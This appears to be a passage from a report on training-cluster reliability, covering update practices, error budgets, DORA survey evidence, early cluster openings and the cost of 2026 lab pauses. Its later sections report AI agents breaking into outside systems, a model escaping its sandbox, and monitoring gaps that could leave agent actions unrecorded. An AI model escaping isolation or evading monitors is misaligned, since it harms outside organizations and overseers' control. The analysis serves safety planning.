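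When ByteRobust changes the code, it normally keeps the same machines and their software environment. In tests on 16,384 GPUs, an update done this way took 65 seconds, about a twelfth of the time needed to requeue the whole job. Keeping the machines also makes a later failure easier to diagnose, because engineers know that only the code changed. If a change waits for a hardware failure, ByteRobust may replace a machine and update the code in the same restart, so engineers can lose this advantage.

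After some updates, ByteDance's engineers go back several steps and repeat them to check that the new code produces exactly the same loss. This lowers ETTR a little but can expose a mistake that causes no error message.

In the company's two long runs on 9,600 GPUs, ByteRobust handled 51 planned updates and 26 rollbacks. Undoing a change therefore seems to have been a normal part of the work. It doesn't follow that half of the updates failed, because the count of planned updates may leave out changes made during recovery from a fault.

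### Error budgets

An error budget is an agreed allowance of failure that tells engineers how fast they may change a system. The idea comes from large online services. If a service should work for at least a share *A* of a period *P*, its budget is

(1 − *A*) × *P*

An availability target of 99.9% over 30 days allows 43 minutes of downtime. Engineers can release changes freely while some of that time remains. Once it runs out, they make only urgent repairs until the service meets its target again.

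A lab could set such a target for the ETTR of a training run. A target of 0.95 allows 36 hours of lost time in 30 days. If faults normally take up 24 of those hours, 12 remain for planned changes, enough for 48 restarts of 15 minutes each. Meta does something similar with spare capacity instead of downtime. Its maintenance trains stop automatically if the reserves for maintenance or failures run out.

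Some changes to a training run save more time than they take, and a downtime budget should allow for them. If a stop of *c* hours makes training faster by a fraction *g*, the run makes up the lost time after about *c*/*g* hours. A 15-minute stop for a 1% speedup takes about 25 hours to make up, so it is worthwhile early in a three-month run but not on the last day.

Downtime is also an incomplete measure of harm. The gradient-clipping bug in BLOOM's training lasted 10 days but would have used none of a downtime budget. To cover such faults, a lab would also have to count failed correctness checks against the budget.

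### Whether fast delivery goes with stability

The best-known evidence on speed and stability comes from ordinary software companies. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has surveyed software workers for more than a decade. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) is based on a survey of nearly 5,000 of them in June and July 2025. It measures speed by how often teams release changes, how long a change takes to reach users, and how quickly teams recover from a failed release. Its measures of instability are the share of releases that need immediate repair and the share that are unplanned responses to incidents.

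DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a myth. It grouped its survey respondents into seven types of team. The two best types, with 20% of respondents each, did well on both measures, and another type, with 10%, did badly on both. This shows that a team can be both fast and stable, but not that any team could speed up without becoming less stable. Good automatic tests or experienced colleagues might make a team both faster and more stable. DORA also cites one type of team as a warning about speed without stability, although it describes those teams as slow.

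AI tools seem to increase speed more than stability. In 2024, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% lower throughput and 7.2% higher instability. In 2025, adoption was associated with higher throughput but still with higher instability, which the industry analyst firm RedMonk (2025) calls unfortunate. DORA's lead, Harvey (2025), writes in *DORA 2025* that AI improves throughput but often reduces stability.

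DORA's shorter publications of 2026 suggest that some of the time goes into checking code. An analysis from March found that developers spend the time they save on writing code on checking it, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-generierter Code verschiebt den Aufwand vom Schreiben zum Prüfen*, a press release from a company that sells code-checking software. In the talk *AI is an Amplifier*, DORA's lead, Harvey (2026), treats code review as one of the bottlenecks that managers need to get past. A report from May describes a dip in productivity over the first one to three months after AI adoption, followed by a rise, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026).

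DORA's survey records what people believe about their own work at one moment, and such beliefs can be badly wrong. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had made them 20% more efficient when it had slowed them down. DORA's measure of adoption also combines how much people use and rely on AI with how much they trust its output. People on teams where AI works well will presumably trust it more, so some of the link between adoption and good results may exist because good results raise the adoption score. This bias can't easily explain the finding on instability, since it would tend to make AI look better.

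Records of actual changes suggest a larger problem. Entrepreneur's *AI Is Accelerating Software Development* cites two years of data from Faros AI on about 22,000 developers. The chance that a merged change would cause an incident more than tripled, and pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%. These are Faros AI's own figures, reported second-hand, and they don't separate AI's effect from that of anything else that changed in those two years. At the company He and colleagues studied, people also reviewed a smaller share of the code, but developers didn't reverse more of it later.

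AI labs can apply only some of the release practices of online services to their training clusters. An online service can release a change to a few users and withdraw it within minutes. In a synchronous training run, a bad change on one machine can stop all the others, and a silent error carries into every later checkpoint. Small, reversible changes suit both settings, but releasing many of them a day makes sense only for the online service.

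### When an early start is worth the trouble

Labs face a similar choice when they build a cluster. Meta put part of Prometheus, its supercluster in Ohio, in tents so that it could open sooner. Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics* (2025) reports that a Meta vice-president said the cluster was already running.

The tents probably had little to do with the very high interruption rate in the cluster's first months. Epoch AI tracks the site with satellite and drone images, and its dates suggest that only conventional buildings were running then. It estimates that those buildings had a capacity equivalent to 87,000 H100s in October 2025. The first four tents were running by the end of August 2026, and raised the total from 419,000 H100 equivalents to 536,000.

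Constructing a building quickly helps only if everything else is ready. At the end of August, 12 more tents at the northern end of the site looked complete but had no power. Epoch AI expected six of them to get power by the end of November 2026 and the other six, on a conservative estimate, in July 2028, so building those last six more slowly would not have delayed their use.

To see when an early start pays off, take a lab that has already bought its chips. It can install them now in a tent, or in six months in a better building. Assume that the chips remain useful for five years from now, that the better site would spend 90% of its time on productive training, and that the tent would always manage only 80%. After *t* months, the tent has completed 0.80*t* months of productive training and the better site 0.90(*t* − 6). The two are equal when

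*t* = (0.90 × 6) / 0.10 = 54 months

The tent stays ahead for four and a half years. After five years it is slightly behind, with 48.0 months of productive training to 48.6. The next table shows how long the lead lasts under other assumptions.

| Permanent gap in productive time | Lead lasts, with a 3-month head start | Lead lasts, with a 6-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 54 months | 108 months |
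| 10 points | 27 months | 54 months |
| 20 points | 14 months | 27 months |
| 30 points | 9 months | 18 months |

Early faults are often temporary, which makes the early start more attractive. If productive training took up only 45% of the tent's first year and 90% of the time after that, the tent would lose 5.4 months of training, the same amount a six-month head start would add. The later site would probably have some early faults too.

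Computing is also worth more now than later, because newer chips do the same work for less. If the value of an hour on these chips falls by 30% a year, the tent provides about 11% more value over five years, even with a permanent gap of 10 points.

So opening a cluster early usually makes sense unless the faults are both severe and lasting. But the calculation assumes that every productive hour gives a correct result, which may not be true on a new cluster. A lab could reduce that risk by starting with small jobs that it can check and repeat. The calculation also leaves out repair staff, who may be hard to find, as the Meta vice-president said the industry was "starved for quality engineers."

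Building quickly can also disrupt other users' work. Converge Digest reports that Meta emptied five neighbouring production data centres to get enough power and cooling for a cluster of 129,000 H100s. Its engineers moved the existing work elsewhere, dug new trenches for fibre cables and designed robots to move the racks. A full assessment of the new cluster would include the work it displaced.

### Faults in test environments

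The systems labs use to test models can be faulty too. In 2026 Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed misconfigured evaluations in which models had reached real organizations. Labs normally isolate tests of risky abilities so that a model can act freely without affecting anyone outside. If the isolation is incomplete, behaviour that would be harmless inside the test can do real damage.

OpenAI had a similar problem in September, when a configuration error gave one of its models limited internet access during research, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI has been reviewing its models' activity since its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, and has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents.

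Incomplete isolation resembles silent data corruption, because the affected test can still run at normal speed on healthy machines and finish with a score. Neither ETTR nor an error budget based on downtime would reveal the fault. The lab has to test the isolation directly, before a run and after any change to the environment. It should also keep its logs where the model can't alter them and be able to stop a test automatically.

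Ordinary reliability engineering mostly deals with accidents. If two independent barriers each fail by chance 1% of the time, both fail together only once in 10,000 times. That calculation does not hold for a capable agent that looks for gaps, because it can keep trying until it finds one. A barrier that is good enough against random faults may therefore be too weak to contain a model.

### What the pauses of 2026 cost

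In August 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at deployment for two weeks after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, and shifted resources towards safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). Anthropic halted some of its evaluations and moved roughly 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

OpenAI's second pause, after the configuration error in September, was broader. It lasted 11 days and stopped both reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's frontier models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents search its research environments for weaknesses. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services, which the company repaired. One flaw was in Brotli, a compression tool that many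 other companies use.

Training resumed on 1 October, with tighter limits on internet access. OpenAI says the search found no route to the internet that agents could easily use while hiding from its monitors. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several other vulnerabilities found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have left hundreds of agent actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times.

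Two weeks is 3.8% of a year, while an ongoing loss of 10% of training time, which is common on large clusters, adds up to 36.5 days a year. Some runs lose more. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, from the lab Reflection, reports that a 21.9-day pretraining run on 6,144 GPUs spent 77.0% of its time on steps that were kept.

| Loss | Days in a year | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week pause | 14 | 3.8% |
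| OpenAI's two pauses together | 25 | 6.8% |
| Standing loss of 10% | 36.5 | 10% |
| Standing loss of 23%, as in Reflection's run | 84 | 23% |

Reflection's run recovered from 103 interruptions, with a median of 9.7 minutes until the first new step. At that pace, all the recoveries would have taken 17 hours, but the run lost about 121, so most of the loss must have come from repeated work and a few much longer stops. The 77.0% figure slightly overstates productive time because it includes the time the chips needed after a restart, typically 34 minutes, to get back to 90% of their normal efficiency.

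By these figures, the pauses take up less time than ordinary unreliability. A lab that normally loses 10% of its time to unreliability could make up for a two-week halt by raising the productive share of its remaining time from 90% to 93.6%. To make up for both pauses, it would have to raise that share to 96.6%.

The comparison treats each pause as a complete halt, which probably overstates the lost computing. The August pause covered one type of training, and other jobs could have used the idle chips. If the paused work normally took half of a lab's computing and nothing replaced it, the loss would be 1.9% of the year's total rather than 3.8%.

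However, a pause can delay a model by more than its length suggests. A lab can plan for a steady loss of computing time, but a sudden halt near the end of a project holds up everyone waiting for that model. OpenAI's September pause also left staff without the frontier models they used in their work, so it reduced research labour as well as computing.

The comparison also ignores that the September pause led to repairs, whereas a standing loss to faults brings no benefit. For a lab that expects a serious incident to halt its work for eight weeks, a two-week pause saves as much time as it takes, on average, if it lowers the chance of that incident by 25 percentage points. A smaller reduction would justify the pause if the lab also counted the harm to other organizations.

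### Whether reliability favours safety or capabilities

More reliable infrastructure could make safety tests more accurate. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 test episodes to see how often a model does something harmful, and 50 of them crash. If 10 of the other 950 are harmful, the measured rate is 1.1%. But long, complicated episodes may be more likely both to crash and to include harmful behavior. If 10 of the crashed episodes would have been harmful, the true rate is 2%. A system that rarely crashes avoids most of this error. But a lab could also get an accurate result on a less reliable cluster by recording why each episode ended and repeating the ones that crashed.

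Complete logs help people investigate incidents and notice problems early. High uptime doesn't guarantee complete logs, as METR and Redwood Research's findings at OpenAI show. Monitoring that almost never goes down can still fail to record the actions that matter.

Reliability might also relieve the pressure to skip checks. A team that has lost a week to hardware faults has a reason to shorten its tests to meet a deadline. A dependable cluster would let it plan enough time for them, although the lab could still use the time it saves for other work.

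The opposing view is that reliability mainly speeds up the development of more capable models, because labs use most of their computing for that. By the earlier estimate, raising the usable share of computing from 90% to 95% increases research effort by about 3.7%.

One reply is that safety researchers share the same clusters, so their work gets the same boost if they keep the same share of computing. This only partly answers the concern, because some safety work depends on calendar time. Outside reviewers need weeks to examine a model, and better checkpoints don't shorten that time. If new models arrive sooner, reviewers have less time for each one.

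Another reply is that a well-funded lab would buy more chips to replace the computing lost to failures, so better reliability may save money more than it speeds up progress. But the lab could spend the savings on more chips.

A recovery system that automatically restarts every failed job may restart one that a person or a monitor stopped for safety reasons. Labs therefore need a way to stop a job so that the recovery system can't restart it.

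The effect seems to depend on what the engineers improve. Hot spares and faster checkpoints mostly let a lab do more training. Complete logs, repeatable tests and isolated environments do more for safety, but they can slow work down, so a lab in a close race has less reason to adopt them. It could decide in advance to set aside part of its reliability gains for safety work. For example, a lab with 100,000 GPUs that raised its usable share from 90% to 95% could reserve one of those five points for safety tests. Its testers would get the equivalent of 1,000 GPUs all year, and everyone else would get the other 4,000.
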